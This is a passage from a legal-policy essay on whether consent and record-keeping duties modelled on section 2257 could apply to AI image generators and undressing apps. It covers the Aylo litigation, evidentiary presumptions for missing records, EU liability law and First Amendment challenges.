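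After December 2020, Aylo checked the uploader's identity but not the identity, age or consent of anyone else in the video. It did not require written consent from everyone shown until 2024, according to 404 Media's *Pornhub's Parent Company to Pay $120 Million to Settle Child Sexual Abuse*. An AI service that checked only its customers' ages would likewise fail to check the people shown in its content.

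### Can a site rely on someone else's paperwork?

The Alabama case shows that a compliance statement may be weak evidence that performers are adults. In 2023 the plaintiff's lawyers worried that an image Aylo had given them showed a child. Aylo's lawyers replied that it was an advertisement, and that the advertiser had posted a section 2257 statement saying everyone in it was an adult.

In the *Memorandum of Opinion and Order on Discovery Protocol* (2023), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama wrote that Aylo's checks on disputed images might amount to no more than studios' promises that they had followed the law. It was not clear that Aylo had ever held the records, and the plaintiff did not have to trust the studios, since prosecutors had charged some of them with sex trafficking. The judge sent the disputed images to the state attorney general's office for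 safekeeping and said Aylo could defend itself by producing the actual records.

The judge later refused to decide the case without a trial. In August 2026, Aylo agreed to pay $120 million to settle the Alabama and California lawsuits, without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge has given the deal preliminary approval, according to Law360's *Pornhub Gets Initial Nod For $120M Child Content Class Deal*.

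Other sites have done better by relying on section 230. In January 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that section 230 shielded the owner of OnlyFans, a subscription site, from a lawsuit over a user's video, as Goldman reports in *Section 230 Immunizes OnlyFans for User-Uploaded Video (Again)*. In a similar dispute before the Fourth Circuit, Gupta Wessler's *Opening brief* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs are suing porn companies over the companies' own conduct.

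A generation service would find it much harder to blame the user, because its own model makes the image. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (*Deepfake Liability*, 2026) argue that section 230 does not protect the companies that develop generative AI, and that courts should treat a model without basic safeguards as a defective product. They prefer this to suing deepfake makers, who are hard to identify and usually can't pay. Their argument is strongest against a company that runs its own model, because a developer that has published its model cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

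Sites that show AI-generated images could say that the uploader made them. A record-keeping duty for AI would therefore work better if it fell mainly on the service that generates the image, much as section 2257 starts with the person who films.

### Operators in other countries

Adult material crosses borders more easily than the records about it. Judge Revercomb of the US District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the first version of the law in 1989, noting that a large share of the covered images were made overseas. He thought it too burdensome to make American publishers go to Europe or Asia to find each model. Publishers can now rely on copies of the photographer's records, but they still have to trust someone abroad whom they don't know. In 2020 police arrested nine people linked to Czech Casting, another studio whose videos Pornhub carried, on suspicion of offenses including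 human trafficking and rape.

Moving a website abroad may not put it beyond the reach of American courts. In *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2024), a woman alleges that traffickers filmed her as a minor and uploaded the videos to sites run by two Czech companies. A judge first dismissed the companies because they were outside the court's jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit revived the case against them because they used content delivery networks in the United States, servers that keep copies of a site close to its viewers. A foreign site that uses such servers to give American visitors fast video may therefore be subject to American courts. The FTC was also able to act against Aylo, although eight of the 14 companies it sued were Cypriot, Canadian or Irish.

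An AI service is easier to move than a film business because it has no studio or performers. According to a New Jersey lawsuit, the company behind the undressing app ClothOff is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and its operators appear to be in Belarus. A court can rule against operators abroad but be unable to collect money from them or see their records. Lawsuits can still make these services harder to use. The San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing sites in August 2024, and by June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California.

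### Copies that lose their records

When someone copies a video and reposts it, its records don't go with it. Users downloaded GirlsDoPorn videos and posted them again under their own names. Aylo removed the studio's channels in October 2019, after prosecutors charged the studio's owners with sex trafficking, but the FTC says the copies stayed up and dozens were still on Pornhub in September 2021. Aylo had also promised that fingerprinting would stop known videos of child abuse from being uploaded again, but hundreds were between at least 2017 and August 2021.

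An AI image can lose its provenance data as easily as a copied adult image loses the compliance notice on its web page. The service that generated the image has still complied with the law because it holds its record, but a victim who has only the picture can't tell which service to ask. A watermark may survive copying, but only if the service added one.

### Real footage declared synthetic

AI allows a new form of evasion, in which a site claims section 2257's exemption for images of invented people while showing real ones. At least one site, CherryFans, already claims the exemption. Its *18 U.S.C. § 2257 Compliance Statement* (2026), marked as a draft for legal review, says that all the site's images are AI-made and that the site therefore needs no performer records. Nothing suggests that this is untrue, but a site that showed real performers could post the same statement.

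A producer could evade record-keeping duties by falsely claiming that a real performer was AI-generated. The claim would save the cost of keeping records and would hide an underage performer. Few viewers could contradict it now that generated video looks real. Prosecutors would have to prove that the performer exists before they could show that any record was missing. No prosecutor seems to have brought such a case yet.

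The best answer is probably to require anyone who relies on the exemption to keep a different record, showing how each item was generated. CherryFans says it voluntarily stores the model, the prompts and the date for each item, which is roughly what an inspector would want to see. The record would also have to include any images fed into the model, to catch real footage that someone had passed through a generator. Keeping it would be little work for an honest site, but a dishonest one would have to forge a technical history for every video.

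### How much abuse goes through services?

No study has measured what share of abusive images people make through online services rather than on their own computers. The existing figures count different things, but they suggest that people make many of these images through online services.

Indicator, the publication that tested platforms' AI labels, examined 85 undressing websites in July 2025 and found that together they averaged 18.5 million visitors a month. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. People had downloaded these apps 705 million times, but that figure overstates the abuse because many were general photo or face-swapping apps. A single service, Grok, also produced large numbers of sexualized images last winter.

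The best count of downloadable models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which found almost 35,000 public model files made to imitate particular people, 96 percent of which depict identifiable women. Users had downloaded these files almost 15 million times since late 2022, or roughly half a million times a month. Download counts can't be compared directly with website visits because one download can produce thousands of images or none, and some of the files also work on hosted services.

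Running an image generator locally takes more skill and a decent computer, which probably explains why schoolchildren appear in cases about apps. People who make images of child abuse have more reason to work offline. A record-keeping duty on online services would therefore reach much of the casual abuse of classmates and former partners, but much less of the deliberate production of child abuse images.

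### Does the duty burden only those who comply?

The adult industry has long complained that people who exploit children ignore section 2257 while everyone else bears the burden of complying. The evidence largely supports this. The FBI found poor record-keeping but no underage performers at the companies it visited, and the men who committed the abuse described in the lawsuits against Aylo would never have kept records.

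Records give other businesses a simple test for whom to cut off. A bank can't judge whether a woman consented to a video, but it can ask for proof. Aylo's behavior suggests that businesses respond to such pressure. In June 2020 Mastercard threatened Aylo with a $400,000 fine over one Pornhub channel, and Aylo removed the channel. After the card companies stopped processing Pornhub's payments that December, Aylo removed more than ten million videos and asked studios for their section 2257 records. It also removed videos for which studios could not provide records, though nobody had proved that a performer was under age.

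The same events show how such pressure fails. Aylo left the disputed channel's videos on its other sites. It also suspended 35 channels that its own reviewers had flagged, then restored most of them once the threat of fines had passed. The banks had accepted its word that the records existed. A test based on records works only if someone repeatedly asks to see them.

In July 2026 a federal judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from child abuse material on Aylo's sites, as McGrady (2026) reports in *Court*. The ruling gives payment firms a stronger reason to ask for records, but nervous banks may drop every adult business, including those with perfect records.

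Undressing services also depend on large companies. Indicator found that 62 of the 85 sites it examined used Amazon or Cloudflare for hosting or content delivery, and that 54 used Google's sign-in system. At present, those companies must decide for themselves whether a site is abusive. Under a record-keeping law, they could ask a site for its consent records and drop it if it had none. Some sites would survive, since *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) found undressing sites that took cryptocurrency as well as cards.

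Payment pressure has been less effective against open-weight models. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws. Within about two months, reporters found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to another site. Copies that people had already downloaded also still worked.

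## How much does a missing record prove about an AI-generated image?

A bank can drop a website for having no records without deciding whether any particular picture on it is abusive, but a court hearing a claim about one picture has to decide whether that picture is. The missing record may help the court a lot or hardly at all, depending mostly on how common abuse is among the pictures the case could involve.

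### Working out the probability

Bayes' theorem, a standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why. Let U mean that an image is unlawful, and M that its record is missing. Then:

P(U|M) = P(M|U)P(U) / [P(M|U)P(U) + P(M|not U)P(not U)]

The left side is the probability that an image is unlawful, given that its record is missing. P(U) is the share of all images under consideration that are unlawful. P(M|U) is the share of unlawful images that lack a record, and P(M|not U) is the share of lawful images that lack one. The formula divides the unlawful images without records by all images without records.

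Nobody has measured these shares for AI-generated images, so the inputs here are invented. Suppose that 95 percent of unlawful images lack records, and that 10 percent of lawful ones do too, through carelessness or software errors. The table applies these rates to 10,000 images, with two different starting rates:

| | 1% unlawful | 20% unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful images | 100 | 2,000 |
| Unlawful images without a record | 95 | 1,900 |
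| Lawful images without a record | 990 | 800 |
| Chance that an image without a record is unlawful | 9% | 70% |

The record-keeping is equally good in both columns, and only the starting rate differs. A rate of 1 percent might describe everything a service produces, and 20 percent the images that someone has complained about.

In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that her version is more likely true than not. With these error rates, a missing record is enough to show this only if more than about 9.5 percent of the images were unlawful to begin with. Criminal cases require much stronger proof, beyond a reasonable doubt, which courts do not define as a percentage. If it meant 95 percent certainty, two-thirds of the images would have to be unlawful to begin with for a missing record to be enough.

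A rule that treated every image without a record as unlawful would therefore be wrong about ten times in eleven in the left-hand column. If a claimant proves that an image depicts her, the case moves toward the right-hand column, because her proof rules out the many lawful images without consent records that show invented people. The remaining innocent explanations are that she agreed and either the service lost the proof or she now denies it. The share of unlawful images among such cases could be well above 20 percent, since people seldom sue over pictures they approved. It would be lower among complaints from an online form that anyone can fill in anonymously.

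### What counts as missing?

The answer also depends on how often honest companies lose records, and the FBI's inspections of pornography producers give a rough estimate. Of the 29 producers, about 86 percent had broken a record-keeping rule, but only one had no records at all. If AI services were equally careless and "missing" meant any defect in the file, a missing record would raise a starting rate of 20 percent only to 22 percent. If it meant no file at all, the figure would rise to 87 percent. These are rates for companies rather than for images, but they differ so much that a legislature would be unwise to draw the same inference from both failures. The 1988 presumption treated both failures alike, and it applied in criminal trials.

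Fake records also make a missing record weaker evidence. If half of the people who make unlawful images manage to fake a consent record, the share of complained-about images without a record that are unlawful falls from the table's 70 percent to 56 percent. Having a record also becomes less reassuring, because the unlawful share of complained-about images with one rises from 1.4 percent to 12 percent.

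A missing record can support an inference only about the fact it would have documented. A missing consent record, for example, is not evidence that the person depicted is a child.

### When the keeper never made the record

American wage law has long dealt with employers who do not record their workers' hours. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), workers at a pottery plant sued for unpaid overtime. The company's method of counting time could credit a worker with 56 fewer minutes a day than the time clocks showed. But the clocks did not prove how long anyone had worked either, because workers could punch in at any time in a 14-minute period.

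The Court held that a worker must first prove that he did work he was not properly paid for, and produce enough evidence to reasonably estimate the amount of that work. The employer can then rebut the estimate with evidence of the precise amount, or by showing that the estimate is unreasonable. If it does neither, the court may award an approximate sum. An employer that failed to keep the records the law requires cannot complain that the sum is imprecise.

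The missing record in such a case does not prove that anybody worked unpaid. The pottery workers also claimed pay for time spent waiting before and after shifts, but they lost on that point because they had not proved that they had to wait or that they could not use the time as they liked.

A similar rule would help a woman who has proved that a service made fake nudes of her but cannot say how many. If the customer admits to "a few dozen" and the service kept no log, the court could accept 36 as the total unless the service produced a more accurate number. The rule would not help her prove that the service made any of them.

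### When a party destroys or withholds it

Courts are more suspicious of a party that once had the evidence. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its present form since December 2015, applies when a party loses electronic information it should have preserved for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the information can't be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss.

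A judge may presume that lost information was unfavorable, or let a jury do so, only after finding that the party that lost it meant to keep it from the other side. The party can escape the presumption by showing that it took reasonable steps, that a copy survives elsewhere, or that the loss was an accident. The committee that drafted the rule explained in a note, reproduced on the *Rule 37* page of EDRM, an electronic-evidence organization, that even gross negligence "does not logically support that inference." Careless people also lose evidence that would have helped them, so in the formula, carelessness makes a record about as likely to go missing in a lawful case as in an unlawful one.

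This was a change for some courts. Before 2015, five federal appeals circuits had treated negligence as enough in at least some cases, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*. The older rules still apply to physical evidence.

The rule would do little about missing consent records because it covers only information that a party had and lost, and a service that never asked for consent had no record to lose. The duty to preserve information also begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and breaking a separate record-keeping law does not by itself prove a breach of that duty. A service that automatically deletes its logs after 30 days would probably be safe until the depicted person complained, but it would then have to stop deleting anything about her.

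European Union law will soon make it riskier for companies to withhold evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. It covers software, including AI that people use over the internet, and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The injured person must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, she can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company shows that it was as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

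An undressing app would be an obvious target for such a claim, and its operator could not reduce its liability by blaming the customer who uploaded the photograph. But the directive compensates only certain kinds of harm, including medically recognized psychological damage. According to the preamble, a breach of privacy alone is not enough, so a victim without a diagnosis would have to use other laws.

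The disclosure duty also covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal," and a company that never created a consent record has none to disclose. Another presumption in the directive might fill that gap. Courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. A European law requiring generators to check consent could be written as such a requirement.

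### Did the missing paperwork cause the harm?

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, dealt with this question more directly. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the claimant had first made her claim plausible and taken all proportionate steps to get the evidence from the company herself. If the company disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to test. The company could have rebutted this presumption with evidence that it had met that duty.

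Another presumption would have linked the company's fault to the AI's output. It would have applied only if the company had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the harm and the breach was reasonably likely to have affected the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output harmed her, and the company could have argued that its fault could not have caused the damage. The Commission gave failing to file required documents as an example of a breach that would not qualify.

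A service that does not ask the depicted person for consent may produce an image that it would otherwise have refused to make. Failing to save consent that she gave does not change the image. The record is missing in both cases, so a sensible presumption would let the service show that it did obtain her consent.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it foresaw no agreement among the EU institutions, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a post on a private international law blog. The proposal would have helped few victims of fake nudes get evidence, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems and an ordinary image generator is not one.

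### Presuming that a developer copied a book

The U.S. Senate's proposed *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let a copyright owner request a subpoena by filing a sworn declaration that she believes in good faith that an AI developer trained a generative model on her work. A court clerk would then issue the subpoena, ordering the developer to hand over copies of the work or records that identify it. If the developer failed to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work.

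The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the work was not in its training data. The presumption covers only copying, so the developer could still argue that the copying was lawful. Owners who request subpoenas in bad faith would risk sanctions.

The bill does not require developers to create records, but a developer that kept no list of its training data might be unable to comply with a subpoena. It would then face the presumption for every work anyone asked about. How fair that is depends on the same two error rates as before. If nearly all developers could easily search their training data, a refusal would be suspicious. If many could not, a failure to answer would be weak evidence that a developer had used any particular book.

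The copyright owner also needs much less to start the process than a depicted person would need to prove her case. The owner has to believe that the developer used her work, while a depicted person can compare the image with her own face.

The Senate bill dates from July 2025 and its House counterpart from January 2026. Both went to judiciary committees (GovInfo, 2025), and neither has passed. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) treats the matter as one for the Congress that begins in January 2027, when supporters would have to reintroduce the bill.

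### A hosted service with no consent record

Suppose a woman finds an explicit AI-generated image of herself, and the customer's receipt shows which service made it. She sues the service, which has no record that she agreed. A presumption that she did not agree seems fair because she has shown that the image depicts her and that the service made it, and the service was the party that could have recorded her answer.

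The service could rebut the presumption with other proof of consent, such as a contract, a payment to her, or a message from an account she controls. Evidence that its consent system usually works should not be enough, because it does not show that anyone asked her.

In many cases the presumption would add little, because she can testify that she never agreed and the service has no evidence to contradict her. It would matter more if she had died, since Utah lets heirs sue and they may not know what she agreed to. It would also matter if the service claimed she had consented through a registration system whose logs no longer exist.

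The presumption would work only if the claimant could prove which service made the image, so a service that kept no logs might escape liability while a more careful competitor paid. A legislature could address this with a separate presumption, modeled on the copying presumption in the TRAIN Act. If a claimant produced some evidence that a service made the image, such as a receipt, a watermark or the customer's testimony, and the service could not produce its logs, the court would presume that the service had made it.

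The other weakness is that in Utah the right to sue lasts longer than the duty to keep the record. A service that lawfully destroyed a record should not face a presumption against it unless it knew of the complaint at the time.

### An image from a model on someone's own computer

If the man made the image at home with an open-weight model, no business was involved and probably nobody had to keep a record. None of his images has one, whether he makes them lawfully or not. Both rates in the formula are then 100 percent, so the missing record doesn't change a starting rate of 20 percent.

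A law requiring home users to keep consent records would hardly make a missing record stronger evidence that an image is unlawful, because few users would obey it. Suppose 20 percent of home-made images were unlawful, and 99 percent of the unlawful images and 90 percent of the lawful ones lacked a record. Then about 22 percent of the images without a record would be unlawful. Users might also be able to refuse to keep records that would incriminate them.

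The woman would need ordinary evidence. Her own testimony could establish that she never agreed, and the man's computer might hold her photograph, the finished image and the instructions he typed. Those files could help her prove her case in a way that a missing record could not. If he wiped the drive after receiving a letter from her lawyer, a federal court could find that he meant to deprive her of the evidence and presume that the files were unfavorable to him.

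She would also have to prove that he made the image. An image without a watermark or a matching entry in any service's log may have come from a home computer or from a hosted service whose marks someone removed. A court that treated the absence of a record as proof of home generation would sometimes let a careless service escape liability.

The developer that published the model is even harder to hold liable, because the EU's new directive excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion would not cover a company that charges for access to the same model.

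### A platform with a stripped file

The third dispute concerns a social network that shows the image but did not generate it. The network's copy has no provenance data, so nobody can tell from the file which model made it. The network has no consent record either, but American law does not require it to hold one.

Missing provenance data is weak evidence that an image is abusive, because lawful images often lose their data. Suppose that 20 percent of the images on a platform are abusive, and that 90 percent of the abusive images and 70 percent of the lawful ones have no provenance data. The chance that an image is abusive would then rise from 20 percent to about 24 percent if its provenance data were missing.

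Missing provenance data is also weak evidence that the platform removed it. From January 2027, California will prohibit large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, but a file may have had none when it was uploaded. A claimant would have a much better case if she had the file as the generator delivered it, with the data intact, and could show that the user uploaded that file. The platform could respond with an upload log showing that the data was already gone. If it kept no such log, a court could reasonably presume that the platform removed the data, but not that the platform knew it was doing so or that the claimant had refused consent.

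Her complaint to the platform will often be more useful than any inference. Once she reports the image, the Take It Down Act requires the platform to remove it, whatever the file contains. She should also ask the platform to preserve the original upload and the account details, because the takedown could otherwise erase the best lead to the person who posted it.

### A presumption, a penalty or a lost defense

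Instead of creating a presumption, a law could impose a flat penalty for each missing record or take away a legal defense that the company would otherwise have. The table compares the three approaches for 1,000 complaints against hosted services, using the invented rates from the second column of the first table. Of the 200 unlawful images, 190 have no record and ten have a false one. Of the 800 lawful images, 80 have no record.

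| Consequence | 190 unlawful images, no record | 80 lawful images, no record | 10 unlawful images, false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of no consent | The depicted person wins unless the service rebuts it | She wins unless the service finds other proof of consent | She has to prove that the record is false |
| Flat penalty | The service pays | The service pays the same amount | The service pays nothing |
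| Lost safe harbor | The service loses its defense, and she has to prove her case | The service loses its defense, but her claim should fail | The service may keep its defense |

The presumption helps victims most but also leads to the most serious mistakes. If no service could rebut it, 80 of the 270 findings would be wrong. If services could find other proof of consent in half of the lawful cases, 40 of 230 would be wrong. There would be far more mistakes if courts applied the presumption to all of a service's images without waiting for a complaint.

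With a flat penalty, the missing record is itself the violation, so a court doesn't have to infer anything from it. Congress took this approach with section 2257 in 1990 and made the penalty prison. New York has a related disclosure law that fines advertisers $1,000 the first time they fail to disclose an AI-generated performer and $5,000 for later violations, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*.

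The right fine for a missing record is hard to set. An identity check has cost about $1.50, so if only one missing record in a thousand is found, a $1,000 fine costs a company an average of $1 per missing record, and it saves money by skipping the checks. If inspectors checked every record, the same fine could ruin a company. The start-up in the earlier cost example makes 24,000 covered images a year. If a tenth of its records were missing, it would owe $2.4 million, about 70 times its first-year cost of compliance.

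A modest penalty can also encourage companies to destroy evidence. If a company's file shows that it never asked the depicted person for consent, and her claim is worth $50,000, losing the file and paying a $1,000 penalty costs less. Under a presumption, the company gains nothing by losing the file, because the court assumes the file would have shown that she was never asked.

A flat penalty normally goes to the state, but a legislature could give it to the person harmed instead. California's law on companion chatbots does this, with a minimum of $1,000 per violation. A similar minimum for missing consent records would help victims who cannot put a dollar amount on their distress, a gap in Utah's law.

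Utah relies mainly on the lost safe harbor, the mildest of the three because a missing record harms the service only if someone sues and can prove her case without it. Losing the safe harbor cannot by itself make an innocent service liable, so the rule is safe to apply to any image, however low the starting rate. But it gives little help to someone who cannot prove that she refused, and it gives a company that expects never to be sued no reason to keep records.

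A single law can apply the three consequences to different failures. A small fixed sum suits a clerical mistake, such as a record without a time stamp, because it implies nothing about consent. The presumption suits a missing record, once the depicted person has shown that the image is of her and that the service made it. The presumption would have to be limited to civil cases, as it was in the withdrawn European proposal, which excluded criminal liability. In criminal cases, even at the 70 percent in the right-hand column, three in ten defendants would be convicted over lawful images.

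## Would a duty to record AI generation survive a First Amendment challenge?

A legislature can punish a company for a missing record only if it has the power to require the record. An American company challenging that requirement would argue that it violates the First Amendment. A judge would first ask whether the Constitution protects the images, then how strictly to examine the law, then how well the duty is tailored to the harm. Utah's consent rules do not take effect until January 2027, so the best guide for now is how courts have treated similar laws.

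### Sexual images with no real child in them

In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any picture that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-generated ones. The US Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Earlier cases had let states ban child pornography even when it was not legally obscene, because making it abuses a child and every copy prolongs the harm. Justice Kennedy wrote that virtual images are different because such speech "records no crime and creates no victims by its production" (reprinted in the Berkman Center's *Violence Against Women on the Internet*, a 2002 Harvard online course). He also thought few legitimate producers would make a film about teenage sex if they risked up to 15 years in prison for a first offense.

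The government also argued that prosecutors could no longer tell real images from virtual ones, so Congress had to ban both. Kennedy rejected this argument, reasoning that the government may not suppress lawful speech merely because it resembles unlawful speech.

In Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition, Justice Kennedy's majority opinion did not rule on the ban on "morphing," which means altering an innocent picture of a real child to make it sexual. Nobody had challenged that ban, and he noted that such pictures affect the interests of real children. A fake nude of a classmate belongs in this group. An explicit image of an invented adult is protected speech unless it is obscene, so a law that requires a record for it burdens protected speech.

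The government's fallback argument was that the 1996 law was less a ban than a rule making the accused prove that his picture was lawful. Kennedy wrote that this raised "serious constitutional difficulties," though he did not decide whether the government could ever shift the burden of proof this way. He pointed out that someone who merely distributes a picture may be unable to prove that the performers were adults, or even that they existed, and that producers might not have kept the records they would need. A record-keeping duty would solve this practical problem by ensuring that the proof exists, but it would leave open whether a speaker should have to supply it.

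Justice Thomas agreed with the result and wrote in a concurrence that if technology ever made it impossible to prosecute real child pornography, the government might have a compelling interest in "barring or otherwise regulating" a narrow category of lawful speech. A record-keeping duty regulates speech without banning it, so his opinion is probably the best support for such a duty in *Ashcroft*.

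### Whose speech is it?

A court would most likely treat a person who types a prompt and chooses among the results as a speaker, because that person is expressing something, much as a photographer does. It is less clear whether the AI company is also a speaker. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was the company's speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output.

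A generation service could therefore challenge a record-keeping law even if its model is not itself expressing anything. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers, although ink is not speech. A record-keeping duty that makes images slower or more expensive to generate raises a similar objection.

### Congress tries again, and a man in Wisconsin

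Congress responded to *Ashcroft* in 2003 by narrowing the ban on computer-generated images to those that viewers could not distinguish from pictures of real minors. It also let defendants avoid conviction by proving that no actual minor was involved. This still puts the burden of proof on the defendant, but it is fairer than the 1996 version because the defense also covers possession and computer-made images. A reliable record that a model had made the image would be useful evidence for such a defendant. Congress also created a separate crime for obscene images of minors, whether or not the minors exist.

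The main appellate ruling on AI images, the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), involves that obscenity law. According to the ruling, the government alleges that Steven Anderegg installed Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on his laptop and made hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children. It also alleges that he sent some to a minor on Instagram and explained how he had made them. The government concedes that none of the images shows an actual child.

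A trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, and on August 25, 2026 the appeals court agreed. It relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 ruling that the government cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The government argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, feed the market for real material and waste investigators' time. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and that improved technology does not allow lower courts to revise its rulings. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain.

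Two of the three judges in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* asked the Supreme Court for more guidance. They noted that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major training dataset (2026, full opinion reproduced by Law.co). If generators depend on such images, even a picture of an invented child might have victims. Calvert also thinks the Supreme Court needs to clarify the law (*Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, 2026).

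*Anderegg* makes a duty on home users harder to defend, because the government would be requiring records of files that people may lawfully keep in private. The case matters much less for a duty on generation services, because *Stanley* gives nobody a right to receive obscene material from someone else. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a man's conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children.

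### Did the Supreme Court lower the bar in 2025?

The outcome could depend on which level of scrutiny the court applies. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Thomas wrote for the US Supreme Court's majority that the Court had only once found that a speech law triggered strict scrutiny and survived it. That law concerned support for foreign terrorists.

*Paxton* concerned the ages of viewers rather than performers. A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Violators face penalties of up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gets in. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, six to three.

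Thomas reasoned that a state's power to keep such material from children includes the ordinary means of exercising that power, such as asking for identification. He concluded that adults have "no First Amendment right to avoid age verification," so the burden on them is only incidental to a legitimate rule about children.

The government could adapt this reasoning to section 2257 by arguing that because Congress may forbid anyone to film a child in a sexual scene, it may also require proof that the performer is not a child. Thomas observed that a shopkeeper who need not check ages can escape liability by claiming he thought a 16-year-old buyer was 17. Congress passed section 2257 to stop producers from making a similar excuse. On this view, the strict test that the Third Circuit used in 2020, following *Reed*, was too severe. The Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which criticizes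 the ruling, says it lets judges apply a milder test to burdens on speech than to bans, and a record-keeping duty is a burden.

The producers have a good answer because the Texas law covers material that is unprotected when the viewer is a child, while a film of consenting adults is protected regardless of who made it, unless it is obscene. *Constitutional Law Leading Case*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that the ruling will have limited impact because no other kind of content is protected for adults but not for minors. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, also calls the ruling narrow. The Texas law also forbids sites to keep visitors' identifying information, whereas section 2257 requires producers to keep performers' documents for years.

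*Paxton* therefore seems to help the government defend the age check more than the filing and labeling requirements. In 2018, Judge Baylson similarly upheld age checks by primary producers but struck down the record-keeping requirements.

For AI, the same argument would start from the claim that nobody has a right to make a realistic sexual image of a real person without her consent. If that is true, requiring proof of consent looks like an ordinary way to enforce the rule. But the Supreme Court has never said that nobody has this right. Its list of unprotected speech includes obscenity, defamation and fraud, and many fake nudes are none of these. For example, someone who privately generates one and deceives nobody has probably not defamed the person it depicts.

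### Who has to prove what

*Paxton* also suggests that a law is easier to defend if the government must prove a violation than if the defendant must prove compliance. In 1998 Congress made it a crime to post material harmful to minors for commercial purposes, but gave a defense to sites that checked ages. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in 2004 to let the government enforce that law while the case continued, partly because people may censor themselves when a defense protects them only after a prosecution has begun. Thomas distinguished the Texas law because it requires the state to prove that the site failed to check ages.

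A record-keeping law would be safer if it followed the Texas pattern and required the government or the depicted person to prove that the image was a covered output and that the service had no consent record. A law that banned all such images and let services plead consent as a defense would resemble the 1998 act. Utah's law falls between the two. Its safe harbor is a defense, but the depicted person must state specific reasons in her complaint why the service does not qualify, which spares a careful company some of the risk.

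A civil presumption that the depicted person did not consent would also face a challenge. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made people prove they had not advocated overthrowing the government to get a tax exemption. In a 1986 libel case, the Court held that a private person who sues a newspaper over a matter of public concern must prove that the story was false. A service could cite both cases, but the depicted person could reply that a fake nude of her is rarely a matter of public concern, and that the presumption applies only after she has proved that the service made the image.

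### The milder rule for factual disclosures

Businesses have less protection when the government makes them state facts about what they sell. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require sellers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their own services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

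California's marking rule for AI companies fits this standard fairly well. The model's name and the time of creation are facts about the company's product that nobody is likely to dispute, and hidden data takes up no room in the picture. But not every required disclosure meets the standard. In 2018 the Supreme Court rejected California's notices for pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. One notice would have added 29 words, in as many as 13 languages, to an advertisement that might say only "Choose Life." An appeals court also blocked the health warnings that Texas's pornography law originally required alongside age checks, because their claims were controversial.

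A consent record fits the *Zauderer* rule badly. Customers learn nothing from it, since it stays in the company's files. The service must also ask a third person for permission and refuse the customer if that person says no, which is much more than a disclosure. The government might argue that the duty is ordinary business regulation, like requiring employers to keep wage records. That argument is stronger for an automatic log of every image than for a duty that applies only to sexual ones, because a law that singles out a subject looks like a law about speech.

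### Consent is a stronger reason than labeling

A state defending a consent duty could point to laws against sharing real intimate pictures without permission. The highest courts of Vermont and Minnesota upheld such laws under strict scrutiny, and the Illinois Supreme Court did so under intermediate scrutiny. All three took the harm to victims seriously. A challenger would answer that those laws protect private facts, while a fake reveals nothing true about anyone. But the classmate in the ClothOff lawsuit suffers because people see, or believe they see, her naked body, and knowing that software made the picture may not help her much. A court could well find her interest compelling.

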